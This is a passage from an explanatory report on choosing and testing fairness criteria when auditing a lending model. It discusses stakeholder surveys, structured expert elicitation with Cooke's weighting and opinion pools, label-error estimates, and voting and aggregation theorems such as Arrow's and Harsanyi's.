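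The participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question test of fairness concepts afterwards, so most seem to have understood what they were doing. But Luo and colleagues had given each person about an hour and a half of individual help, which an auditor could hardly offer to thousands of borrowers.

### Community auditors

Other researchers have asked citizens to judge a system's risks rather than choose a statistical criterion. In *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people evaluated descriptions of 13 government systems that use algorithms to inform decisions. They identified the groups at risk and considered trade-offs between ideas of fairness.

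Participants applied similar values from one case to the next while adjusting to the details, and their views of which systems were risky matched experts' severity ratings. But participants who recognised a bias did not always make it a priority for the system's design. An auditor therefore cannot assume that people who notice a disparity also want to test for it.

The study's introduction may have influenced participants' answers. To show them how to audit a system, Jackson and colleagues used a fictional social worker named Eric, whom they portrayed as compassionate and involved with community groups. An example like this makes an unfamiliar task easier, but it also shows people which concerns a good auditor is supposed to have. Participants might have had different priorities if Eric had been a loan officer.

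### The missing lenders and regulators

None of these studies brought developers or regulators together with the people a model affects, although auditors usually face disagreement between those parties. *I think this is fair* cites studies of other parties, namely policymakers and experts in particular fields. *EARN Fairness* describes a study of lending in which data scientists preferred group fairness, while loan experts mainly looked at individual fairness.

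That difference could matter a great deal in an audit, because if a lender's own data scientists and loan officers disagree, the auditor cannot treat "the lender" as having a single preference. Interviewing each group separately records their disagreement but doesn't resolve it. The EARN teams had to resolve theirs, but all their members were on the borrowers' side, so their success is weak evidence that a borrower could reach agreement with a bank that expected to lose money from the result.

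### Small samples and hypothetical stakes

The three studies of credit scoring had 66 participants between them. They used the same data and came from the same research group, so they are not independent confirmations. In EARN, seven of the 18 participants chose conditional statistical parity first. Even if those 18 were a random sample of borrowers, the result would be consistent with support from about 20% to 60% of borrowers. But the sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through social media and their university. The participants' average age was 28.

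These studies are much better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many people hold each view. Jackson and colleagues had a larger sample, but they did not ask people to choose between criteria such as equalized odds and predictive parity.

Participants in the credit studies were not waiting for a loan, either. The two later studies did not tell them whether the model would rate them as good or bad credit, because earlier research had found that people judge a system as fairer when it favours them. This probably made their answers more impartial than they would be in a real audit, where lenders and refused applicants know how the model affects them.

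Hypothetical questions also make it easy to ask for strict standards. Participants could set a tolerance of 3% without finding out how many applicants would lose loans as a result, or which ones. Metric elicitation is better in this respect, because respondents must accept some errors to avoid others each time they compare models. An auditor could combine the approaches by explaining the criteria, asking for a preference, and then checking that preference against the person's choices between realistic models. If someone says they want equalized odds but repeatedly chooses models with unequal error rates, the auditor should ask why before relying on either answer.

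### When a preference is a reason to adopt a criterion

Even if a large, careful survey found that 70% of borrowers wanted conditional statistical parity, an auditor would need a reason beyond its popularity to use it. The audit is supposed to find out whether the model is fair, and a majority can prefer a test that overlooks harm to a minority. *I think this is fair* (Luo et al.) raises this problem. It suggests that developers could adopt the most popular criterion for each characteristic, but concedes that this might not protect people from biases that are widespread in society.

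One argument for following the survey is that people who have to live with a model's decisions should have a say in how it is judged. This is a good reason to consult them, but the auditor still has to choose whom to consult. Applicants whom the bank refused and borrowers who were approved and then defaulted both have an interest in the criterion, and they may want opposite things. Hiranandani and colleagues don't say how to make this choice, which can determine the result, as can the voting rule that combines the replies.

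People's reasons are often more useful to an auditor than their votes. The EARN participant who objected to conditional statistical parity was in a minority, but an auditor can investigate the objection. If age strongly affects credit history in the lender's data, comparing only applicants with similar histories will hide part of the difference between age groups, however popular the criterion is. The participants who worried about telephones also gave the auditor a reason to check whether that input predicts repayment at all.

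A stated preference has more influence if the parties have agreed beforehand to act on it. Without such an agreement, a clear preference may only make the disagreement clearer, as it did when Upstart and its monitor could not agree on how much accuracy to give up. A lender can consult borrowers and still keep its own criterion, but this is much harder if it has agreed in advance who will take part, which criteria they can choose from, and that it will accept the result.

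## Structured expert elicitation

The choice of fairness criterion depends on what stakeholders value, but also on facts that nobody has recorded, such as how many refused loan applicants would have repaid. If an auditor can't run an experiment to find out, they can ask experts. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining and combining experts' judgements, designed to limit known biases such as overconfidence. Governments and researchers have used it to estimate the safety of nuclear plants, the hazards of volcanoes and the melting of ice sheets.

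An auditor could also ask a panel which criterion is right, but that question is harder to put to experts because nobody can check the answer.

### Four procedures

In a Delphi study, participants answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons people gave, and participants answer again. The rounds continue until the answers settle or enough people agree. Anonymity stops a senior banker from swaying a junior one by rank, and it lets people change their minds without embarrassment. But some may move towards the majority only because it is the majority. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of surgery for childbirth injuries, criticises Delphi and committees for removing uncertainty by pushing participants to agree, which is a problem if an auditor needs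 to know how far the experts disagree.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion. Each expert investigates the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the experts discuss why the answers differ. Sometimes they have read the question differently, or one knows of evidence that the others don't. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) uses the protocol to estimate how much AI could increase the damage from cyberattacks.

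The Sheffield framework also begins with private judgements and a discussion, but the group then settles on a single probability distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so experts can accept the result without giving up their own opinions. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 papers on clinical trials and found that over half used some version of this framework.

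Only 22 of those papers reported training the experts beforehand. Training can include practice questions and a dossier of existing evidence. Some researchers worry that experts who receive a dossier will treat the exercise as a test and repeat the published figures. In an audit, the lender holds most of the evidence and could also influence the estimates by choosing what goes into the dossier.

In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts first answer "seed questions" from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. The analyst then gives more weight to the experts who did well.

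### Linear and logarithmic pools

Unless the experts agree on one distribution, somebody has to combine several. Let fᵢ(x) be the probability density that expert i gives to the value x, and let the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The linear opinion pool is a weighted average:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities instead, then rescales the result so that the total probability is 1:

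f(x) ∝ f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ

The logarithmic pool gives more influence to an expert who is nearly certain. If one expert thinks an event has a 1% chance and another thinks it has a 50% chance, the linear pool with equal weights gives 25.5% and the logarithmic pool about 9%. If the first expert had said zero, the logarithmic pool would give zero too, whatever the second expert thought. Opposing parties in an audit should therefore prefer the linear pool, in which one side's expert cannot rule out a possibility alone. Cooke's model also uses the linear pool.

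Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, show why the common shortcut of averaging experts' percentiles is a mistake. If one expert is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging gives a range of 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. The linear pool, which averages their probabilities instead, keeps both possibilities. In a real case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distribution was close to the correct answer of 200.

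### How Cooke's weights work

For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle estimate (the median), and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The expert's weight depends on a calibration score C and an information score I:

weight ∝ C × I if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise

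The calibration score measures how well the ranges matched reality. Suppose there are N seed questions, pₖ is the share of true values that should fall in range k, and sₖ is the share that did. Then:

C = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ))

Here χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard measure of how far counts differ from their expected values by chance. C is therefore roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. If the true values for ten seed questions fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 times in an expert's four ranges, the expert scores 0.83. An overconfident expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores 0.002, so the first expert gets over 400 times the weight if their information scores are equal.

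The information score rewards narrow ranges:

I = average over the seed questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

To find rₖ, the analyst takes an interval that covers every expert's numbers and the true value, extends it by 10% at each end, and calculates the share that range k takes up. Information scores vary much less than calibration scores, so an expert cannot make up for poor calibration by sounding precise. The analyst usually chooses the cut-off α that gives the pooled distribution the best score when it is scored as another expert.

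The calibration formula assumes that the seed questions are independent. If they all concern repayment in the same recession, one surprise can push every true value in the same direction and make a good expert look poorly calibrated. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations with related questions in which the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts in a test that should reject 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions appeared to carry only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. An auditor of a lender should therefore draw seed questions from different years, products and institutions.

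### Does performance weighting beat equal weighting?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 33 professional studies, and performance weighting did better in all but one. In an earlier set of 45 studies, it did better in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two problems with the earlier comparison. The researchers scored each method by the product of calibration and information, which Cooke's model also uses to set the weights, and they calculated that product on the same seed questions. A method that selects experts for doing well on certain questions should score well on those questions. Cooke (2008) accepted that this was the most important issue raised by a critic, Robert Clemen, who doubted that the advantage would extend to new questions.

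Cooke and his co-authors later compared performance weighting with equal weighting on 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They set the weights using 80% of a study's seed questions, scored the pooled distributions on the rest, and repeated this for the different splits. Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies, and its score was on average 1.63 times that of equal weighting. This advantage came from narrower distributions. Equal weighting was better calibrated, with a mean calibration score of 0.54 against 0.43.

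Comparing prediction errors is more informative, because the weights do not directly depend on how close an expert's middle estimate comes to the truth. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle estimates produced errors 65% larger than the most elaborate form of performance weighting did, and 46% larger than an equally weighted linear pool did. The equally weighted pool's errors were therefore only about 13% larger than those of the performance-weighted one, so most of the improvement came from asking the experts for their uncertainty and pooling it properly.

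Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are due to luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each shuffled expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. If the differences were luck, the real experts' average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues conclude that equal weighting cannot be as good as performance weighting. This doesn't quite follow, because a short test may identify the better experts too unreliably to be useful. In one study of ice sheets, seven experts' weights swung between 0 and 1 depending on which 13 of the 16 seed questions the analyst used. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined where the true values fell within each expert's distribution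 in that study. Which question was asked explained 55% of the variation, and which expert answered it explained less than 2%.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, whereas ten seed questions are usual. It also cites several studies in which equal weighting did about as well as the alternatives.

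Results from other settings are mixed. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports that performance weighting had the higher combined score in 62% of cases when the World Health Organization asked experts which foods transmit various diseases. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), a study of Covid-19 predictions, performance weighting improved computer models' forecasts of deaths and worsened people's, but these effects reversed with a different method of filling in missing forecasts.

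The case for performance weighting in an audit is therefore moderate. A narrow but wrong estimate could do more damage than a wide one, since it might turn a failure into a confident pass. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* notes that the least accurate experts typically give the most precise answers. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but seed questions are worth asking even if the auditor doesn't use them to set weights. About three-quarters of the experts in the 49 studies failed a calibration test at the 5% level. Some, but probably not most, may have failed because the seed questions were related.

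### Estimating label error in the loan example

The finding that the loan model satisfies equalized odds depends on the assumption that 560 of the 620 people it refused in group B would not have repaid. If some of those 560 would have repaid, the data contain label error, meaning that the presumed outcome differs from the one that matters.

Suppose x of them would have repaid. Group B then has 300 + x repayers, of whom the model approved 240, and 700 − x non-repayers, of whom it approved 140.

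| Presumed non-repayers refused in B who would have repaid | True positive rate in B | False positive rate in B | Gap from A's true positive rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0 points |
| 28 (5%) | 73% | 21% | 7 points |
| 112 (20%) | 58% | 24% | 22 points |

The model clearly fails equalized odds with 112 errors, but with 28 the result depends on the tolerance. The results for demographic parity and predictive parity are unchanged, because neither criterion depends on what refused applicants would have done.

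The table assumes no such errors in group A, which would be strange if the lender judged both groups in the same way. If 20% of the 320 presumed non-repayers whom the model refused in A would also have repaid, A's true positive rate drops to 72%. The gap shrinks from 22 points to 14, and the rest remains because the model refused many more presumed non-repayers in B. An equal rate of label error can therefore hide unequal treatment, and an auditor needs estimates of the error rate for both groups.

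The Fairness Compass advises against equalized odds when the outcome records are unreliable, as does *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, which tests a medical model for fairness. Elicitation is less drastic because the auditor can keep the criterion and check whether a plausible amount of error would change the verdict. With a tolerance of 10 points and no errors in A, the model fails if at least 43 of the 560 would have repaid. The auditor should not tell the experts this number, because anyone with a stake in the outcome would then know which estimates produce a pass.

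### From a spread of estimates to a verdict

Suppose two experts estimate how many of the 560 would have repaid. To calculate the chance of a failure, the auditor can spread each expert's probability evenly within each range, as Cooke's model does.

| | 5% chance of being below | Middle estimate | 5% chance of being above | Chance that the gap exceeds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 29% |
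| Expert 2 | 40 | 112 | 200 | 93% |

An equally weighted linear pool puts the chance that the model exceeds the tolerance at 61%. A logarithmic pool of the two experts' chances gives 70%, and averaging their percentiles gives 77%. Under all three methods, the model fails if the audit fails any model that is more likely than not to exceed the tolerance, and passes if the auditor must be 90% sure before reporting a failure. The parties should therefore agree on the burden of proof before the experts answer. The experts cannot set it for them, because it depends on whether it would be worse to condemn a fair model or to clear an unfair one.

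A fuller analysis would also include uncertainty about group A. Murray and colleagues handle several uncertain quantities with a Monte Carlo simulation, which fits a distribution to each expert's three-point estimates, then repeatedly draws a random value for each quantity and calculates the result. An auditor could draw error rates for A and B in the same way and count how often the gap exceeds the tolerance. The draws should allow the two error rates to rise and fall together, because the errors may share a cause. For example, a lender that is too cautious about self-employed people will wrongly refuse some in both groups.

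### Other facts that experts can estimate

Experts can also estimate the harm of a wrong refusal, as long as the question describes something observable. For example, analysts can ask how many of 100 creditworthy applicants refused a loan of this kind take out a payday loan within three months, rather than how bad it is to be refused a loan. The more specific question has an answer even if nobody has collected the data. Cooke and colleagues recommend describing an experiment that would in principle settle the question, which often leads analysts to similar data they can use for seed questions.

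These estimates can change which criterion seems sensible. Raising group B's approvals to match group A's helps B on average only if a default harms a borrower less than half as much as a repaid loan helps them. Experts can estimate the fees, higher interest and years of damaged credit that follow a default, but they can't say how a borrower should weigh these against owning a car.

The reasons for different base rates are harder to estimate. An auditor might ask experts how many of 1,000 applicants in B would repay if they had the same incomes and job security as those in A. A high answer would suggest that most of the gap comes from economic conditions. But seed questions are a weaker check here, because the answer to a "what if" question is rarely known. The closest substitutes are sudden changes whose effect on repayments was measured, such as a rise in the local minimum wage.

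### Asking a panel which criterion is right

A panel could instead vote on whether the audit should use equalized odds or demographic parity. Cooke's method cannot help with this, because no seed question about which criterion is right has a known answer. An analyst could weight the votes by performance on factual seed questions, but predicting default rates well gives a person no special claim to decide whether applicants should bear the effects of past exclusion. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls selecting a fairness metric a policy choice, because the trade-offs differ between uses such as critical care and screening.

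Agreement also means less when experts vote on values than when they estimate facts. When lending experts independently reach similar estimates of the repayment rate, the most likely explanation is often that they have similar evidence, but a panel may agree on a fairness criterion only because its members have similar jobs.

No published study appears to have used structured elicitation to select the fairness criterion for an audit. The closest work is in health care, where *Towards Trustworthy and Equitable Healthcare AI*, by Han, Jo and colleagues, proposes defining fairness domains and metrics for consensus. A panel would have many metrics to choose from. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* found 63 in 42 studies and concluded that the definition of fairness remains unclear.

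### Consensus on fairness in health AI

Researchers have often used Delphi to write general guidance on health AI. One of the largest projects, STANDING Together, produced recommendations on the data behind medical AI. In the first online round, 194 people from 25 countries voted on 30 draft items (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*). The second round had 106 voters, and the third, which covered one late addition, had 71.

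The online rounds removed an item only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and no item reached that threshold. Then 26 people met for two days in Birmingham, England, where an item needed 70% of the vote to stay in. They removed three items and added one, leaving 29. Both thresholds are defensible, but they set different standards for consensus. An item could survive the online rounds with the support of just over a quarter of voters and then fail at the meeting with the support of two-thirds.

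The recommendations cover label error at length. Under them, whoever compiles a data set should explain how its labels were produced and identify those at high risk of bias, especially when one quantity stands in for another. Alderman and colleagues give the example of an American algorithm that used past health spending to represent medical need. Black patients had received less care for the same illness, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

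The recommendations ask developers to report how their models perform for different groups and to document any attempt to change this, including the metrics and thresholds, but they do not choose a fairness criterion. They also do not endorse or recommend statistical fairness methods, because researchers are still debating whether such methods are valid. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes another project, FUTURE-AI, which brought together 117 experts from 50 countries and made fairness one of its six guiding principles. A lender and a civil rights group could both accept that principle and still disagree about every criterion in an audit.

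High agreement can also reflect existing rules. *Ethical Considerations in Health Technology Assessment for Precision Medicine*, a Greek Delphi study, found that panellists readily accepted statements about detecting algorithmic bias. It attributes this partly to the EU's AI Act and earlier consensus projects, which had already made such work a professional duty. Passing a threshold shows that enough voting panellists accepted a particular wording. This is useful evidence that similar people would put up little resistance to a standard, but it does not show that the standard is correct.

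### Who counts as an expert

For factual questions, a panel should consist of people who estimate well, and reputation is a poor guide to who they are. Cooke reports in the magazine Resources that forecasting skill does not correlate with citations or status. Experience can help, though. In one of Cooke's studies, teachers at a technical training institution did better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and information.

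People who have dealt with a lending system as applicants or advisers may know things that its designers do not. A debt adviser sees what happens to families after a refusal. An applicant who was refused by one bank and then repaid a loan from another is an example of label error. One person's experience is weak evidence of how common such cases are, but it can help the auditor decide what to ask. *Principles for Responsible AI in Health Professions Education, Research, and Care* describes a Delphi study that included patients and caregivers for both their lived experience and their expertise in AI, technology or ethics. A lending panel that required both would exclude most of the people whom banks refuse.

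Seed questions give people without credentials a way to earn influence. If a debt adviser estimates repayment rates better than a bank's head of risk, Cooke's model gives the adviser more weight. But the choice of questions affects who gains weight, because bank staff will do well on questions about default rates in the bank's own portfolio, and debt advisers on questions about what refused applicants do next. The parties should approve the seed questions together, or let a neutral analyst choose them.

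### How the choice of panel can decide the result

When all panel members' estimates are weighted equally, the choice of members determines how much weight each view gets. Suppose four members of a five-person panel share Expert 1's estimates and one shares Expert 2's. The pooled chance that the loan model fails is then 42%. If four members share Expert 2's estimates and one shares Expert 1's, it is 80%. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, the model would pass with the first panel and fail with the second, so whoever picks the panel determines the verdict even if every member answers honestly.

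Panels that vote have the same weakness. *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* reports a Delphi study in which 55 of 63 items reached the required 80% agreement. The final round had 27 panellists, 21 of them from Portugal. Eight worked for technology companies and two represented patients. An item needed 22 votes, so the technology company members could have blocked any item by voting together, but the patient representatives could not. One of the eight items that fell short called for making information public about the data and statistical methods behind AI systems, and the overall result does not show who opposed it.

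An auditor can reduce these problems by letting each party nominate the same number of experts and having all of them declare conflicts of interest. The auditor should also break down the results by group, as the STANDING Together team did after each online round. If the lender's nominees put the chance of failure at 29% and the borrowers' nominees put it at 93%, the auditor should publish both figures along with the 61% average, because the average alone would hide the two sides' disagreement about the evidence.

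## Combining conflicting rankings and weights into one choice

If the parties have explained their preferences and still disagree, an auditor can combine their answers by a formal rule. Opinion pools do this for estimates of a fact. For preferences, the usual choices are a vote on rankings or a weighted sum of scores. Neither is necessarily neutral, because the result can depend on who wrote the list of options, how the auditor measures each gap, and how many votes each party gets.

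### A vote with no winner

Suppose three parties rank the criteria for auditing the loan model. The developer puts predictive parity first, because it wants an approval to mean the same thing in both groups. The regulator puts demographic parity first, because it can check this criterion without repayment records. A borrowers' group puts equalized odds first, because that criterion protects applicants who would repay.

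| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Predictive parity | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
| Regulator | Demographic parity | Predictive parity | Equalized odds |
| Borrowers' group | Equalized odds | Demographic parity | Predictive parity |

In pairwise votes, predictive parity beats equalized odds, equalized odds beats demographic parity, and demographic parity beats predictive parity, each by two to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each party's ranking is consistent.

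The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In the same essay, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, he also argued for majority decisions. If jurors judge a question of fact independently, and each is right more often than not, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. This argument gives a majority of these three parties no special authority, because they are not estimating a fact.

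An auditor could hold two rounds, matching the winner of the first against the remaining criterion. If the first round is between predictive parity and equalized odds, predictive parity wins, then loses to demographic parity. Whichever criterion is left out of the first round wins the second, so the auditor can determine the result by setting the order.

The Borda count scores all the options at once instead of in separate rounds. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Here every criterion gets three points, so they tie.

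Suppose somebody proposes counterfactual fairness as a fourth criterion. The regulator ranks it second and the other two parties rank it last. With four criteria, a first place is now worth three points.

| | Developer | Regulator | Borrowers' group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Predictive parity | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Equalized odds | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

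Demographic parity wins, even though counterfactual fairness, the added criterion, finishes far behind and nobody has changed their ranking of the original three. A regulator that foresaw this would have a reason to propose counterfactual fairness even if it did not want that criterion chosen. The developer could do the same with any criterion that it ranked second and the others ranked last. The parties should therefore settle the list of criteria before anyone reveals a ranking.

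### Arrow's theorem

A better voting rule cannot remove all of these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet five conditions at once. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), they are:

- The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
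- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- There is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Majority voting between pairs fails the second condition. The Borda count fails the fifth, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition concerns different rankings of a fixed list, so adding a criterion does not strictly test it. A strict test keeps all four criteria on the ballot throughout. If the regulator, like the others, ranks counterfactual fairness last, the other three criteria tie at six points. If the regulator then moves counterfactual fairness up to second place, demographic parity stays at six while predictive parity drops to five. Demographic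 parity now ranks above predictive parity, though no party has changed how it ranks those two against each other.

Whether a good rule must satisfy independence is debatable. A regulator that ranks counterfactual fairness between demographic parity and predictive parity may see a large difference between those two, and the Borda count uses that information. According to the encyclopedia, Gerry Mackie similarly argues that voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were relevant to comparing Al Gore with George W. Bush in 2000, since Nader was on the ballot. However, rank is a crude measure of how strongly anyone feels, because it depends on which other options are on the list.

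The theorem also does not apply if the options can be placed along a line so that each party has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces a proper ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. The three criteria in the example cannot be arranged this way, because the middle one could not be anyone's last choice, and each criterion is somebody's last choice.

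Tolerances fit the pattern much better. If the parties have agreed to use the impact ratio but want minimums of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, a majority will normally prefer 0.80 to either of the others. Voting is therefore better suited to setting a tolerance than to choosing a criterion. Discussion may help with choosing the criterion, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes moves people's preferences towards this pattern.

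### Misreporting a ranking

The regulator could also have misreported its ranking when it placed counterfactual fairness second. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that misreporting sometimes gets a voter a better result under nearly every voting rule that accepts any rankings, always names a single winner, and allows at least three options to win. The only exceptions are rules that always choose the same voter's favourite among the options that can win.

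Suppose all three parties think counterfactual fairness is the worst of the four criteria. If they vote honestly, the other three tie at six points each. Each party can break the tie in favour of its first choice by moving counterfactual fairness up to second place, which takes points from the other two. But if all three parties do this, counterfactual fairness wins with six points to the others' four each, even though every party likes it least.

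Misreporting a ranking works only if a voter can guess how others will vote. Guessing is hard in a national election but easy in an audit, where the parties have often argued in public for months. An auditor can make misreporting more awkward by asking each party to give reasons for its full ranking. A developer that ranked counterfactual fairness second would then have to defend that placement.

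### Harsanyi's theorem

Rankings don't show how much better one option is than another, so an auditor might ask for scores instead and add them up. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding. Suppose that each person and the group judge uncertain prospects by expected utility, meaning the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a constant plus a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

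The philosopher David Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, applies this theorem to measures instead of people. Someone choosing a prediction algorithm may care about several measures of accuracy and several of fairness. Kinney imagines one "myopic" agent for each measure M, who cares about nothing else and assigns a utility u_M to each value it can take. His condition, which he labels D, is that if two lotteries over the measures' values have the same expected utility for every one of these agents, they must also have the same expected value overall. It follows that:

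overall value = α + Σ w_M × u_M

Here α is a constant and w_M is the weight on measure M.

The proof is by contradiction. If the overall value is not a weighted sum, there are two lotteries that every myopic agent considers equally good but that differ in overall value, which D forbids. For example, suppose accuracy and fairness each score 0 or 1, and the overall value is their product because a model is worthless unless it is both accurate and fair. One lottery gives an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0), and another gives an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). Expected accuracy and expected fairness are both 0.5 in each lottery, but the expected product is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second, so multiplying violates D.

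A defender of multiplication could reject D for this reason. Kinney says the theorem can accommodate such views if one adds a utility function that depends on both measures together. That is correct, but it makes the conclusion much weaker, because once the product of accuracy and fairness can count as a component, almost any way of judging a model can be written as a weighted sum.

### Objections to the condition

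Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have argued that we should judge options by how people fare once the uncertainty is over, not by whether they were indifferent beforehand. A model certain to score 0.5 on both accuracy and fairness has the same expected scores as a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so D requires indifference between them. But the coin toss always leaves one measure at zero, which seems a good reason to avoid it.

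Kinney concedes that this objection is strong when the utilities belong to real people, because a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another. He replies that his myopic agents are imaginary and stand for the separate concerns of one decision-maker, so trading one concern off against another wrongs nobody.

This reply limits how an auditor can use the theorem. Kinney's argument is about how one agent should combine its own concerns. In a dispute between a developer, a regulator and borrowers, each measure may represent the interests of a real party, so the objection he concedes applies in full.

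Kinney also reports a result by the economist John Weymark, who showed that the weighted sum no longer follows in general if D is replaced by the weak Pareto principle. This principle requires only that a lottery with higher expected utility on every measure have a higher overall value. But multiplying the scores violates weak Pareto too. If we raise the zeros in the second lottery of the earlier example to 0.1, its expected score on each measure becomes 0.55, against 0.5 in the first lottery, but its expected product is only 0.1, against 0.5. We can build a similar example against any rule that breaks D, provided that the overall judgement follows expected values and some outcome is better than another on every measure. Weymark's exception matters where the measures are so opposed that no such outcome exists.

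The theorem doesn't determine the weights. D doesn't even require them to be positive. Positive weights require the further assumption that improving one measure without worsening another is an improvement overall. Kinney leaves the weights and the shape of each utility function to moral and political debate, but these are the questions an auditor's stakeholders already dispute.

### Kinney's COMPAS example

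Kinney illustrates the method with ProPublica's COMPAS data. He measures accuracy with the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and fairness with the gap in false negative rates between Black and other defendants. Because he treats "will not re-offend" as the positive class, a false negative is a person who did not reoffend but whom the tool rated as a risk, which ProPublica called a false positive. With the tool's scores converted into probabilities, the false negative rate is about 44% for Black defendants and 29% for others.

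COMPAS scores −0.459 on the Brier score, −0.740 on the logarithmic score and −0.145 on the equal opportunity gap, where zero is the ideal for all three. Kinney first defines utility as 1 divided by the absolute value of each score, which gives 2.18, 1.35 and 6.90. COMPAS then looks best to somebody who puts all the weight on equal opportunity, the criterion it is famous for violating. Kinney says one response is to accept that COMPAS is even more inaccurate than it is unfair. Another is to change the utility function for fairness. Taking the natural logarithm of 6.90 lowers it to 1.93, and COMPAS then looks best to somebody who cares only about the Brier score.

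The reversal comes entirely from the choice of scale. A Brier score and a gap in error rates have no common unit, so comparing their sizes means little. Kinney recommends using the overall value to compare algorithms under fixed weights, not to judge one algorithm by itself.

### Choosing a scale for each gap

The scale can also determine which of two models ranks higher. An example is the loan model and its variant from the first section, which approves fewer non-repayers in group B so that the same share of approved applicants repays in each group.

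| Gap between groups A and B | Loan model | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate (demographic parity) | 18.0 points | 28.0 points |
| Error rates, larger gap (equalized odds) | 0 | 14.3 points |
| Repayment among the approved (predictive parity) | 22.6 points | 0 |
| Average with equal weights | 13.5 points | 14.1 points |

Suppose each party cares only about its favourite criterion, so its share of the vote becomes that criterion's weight. With equal shares, the loan model is slightly fairer than the variant. If the developer gets more than 35% of the vote and the other two parties split the rest equally, the variant is fairer.

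The auditor could instead measure each gap as a ratio, so a rate half the other group's counts as a gap of 0.5. The developer would then need about 63% of the weight for the variant to win, because the gap between false positive rates of 5.7% and 20% is much larger as a ratio than as a difference.

In discussing people's tolerances for different criteria, Luo and colleagues suggest putting all the measures on a common scale, such as 0 to 1. That would make the numbers easier to read, but it would not make gaps comparable across criteria, because differences and ratios both already run from 0 to 1 and give different answers. The parties still have to agree on how bad a gap of a given size is under each criterion.

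Scores that people choose for themselves are even harder to add. As Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation*, doubling one party's scores can change which option has the highest total without changing that party's preferences. Limiting everyone to the same range prevents this kind of inflation, but it assumes that every party's full range matters equally.

### Learning weights from ratings of a kidney model

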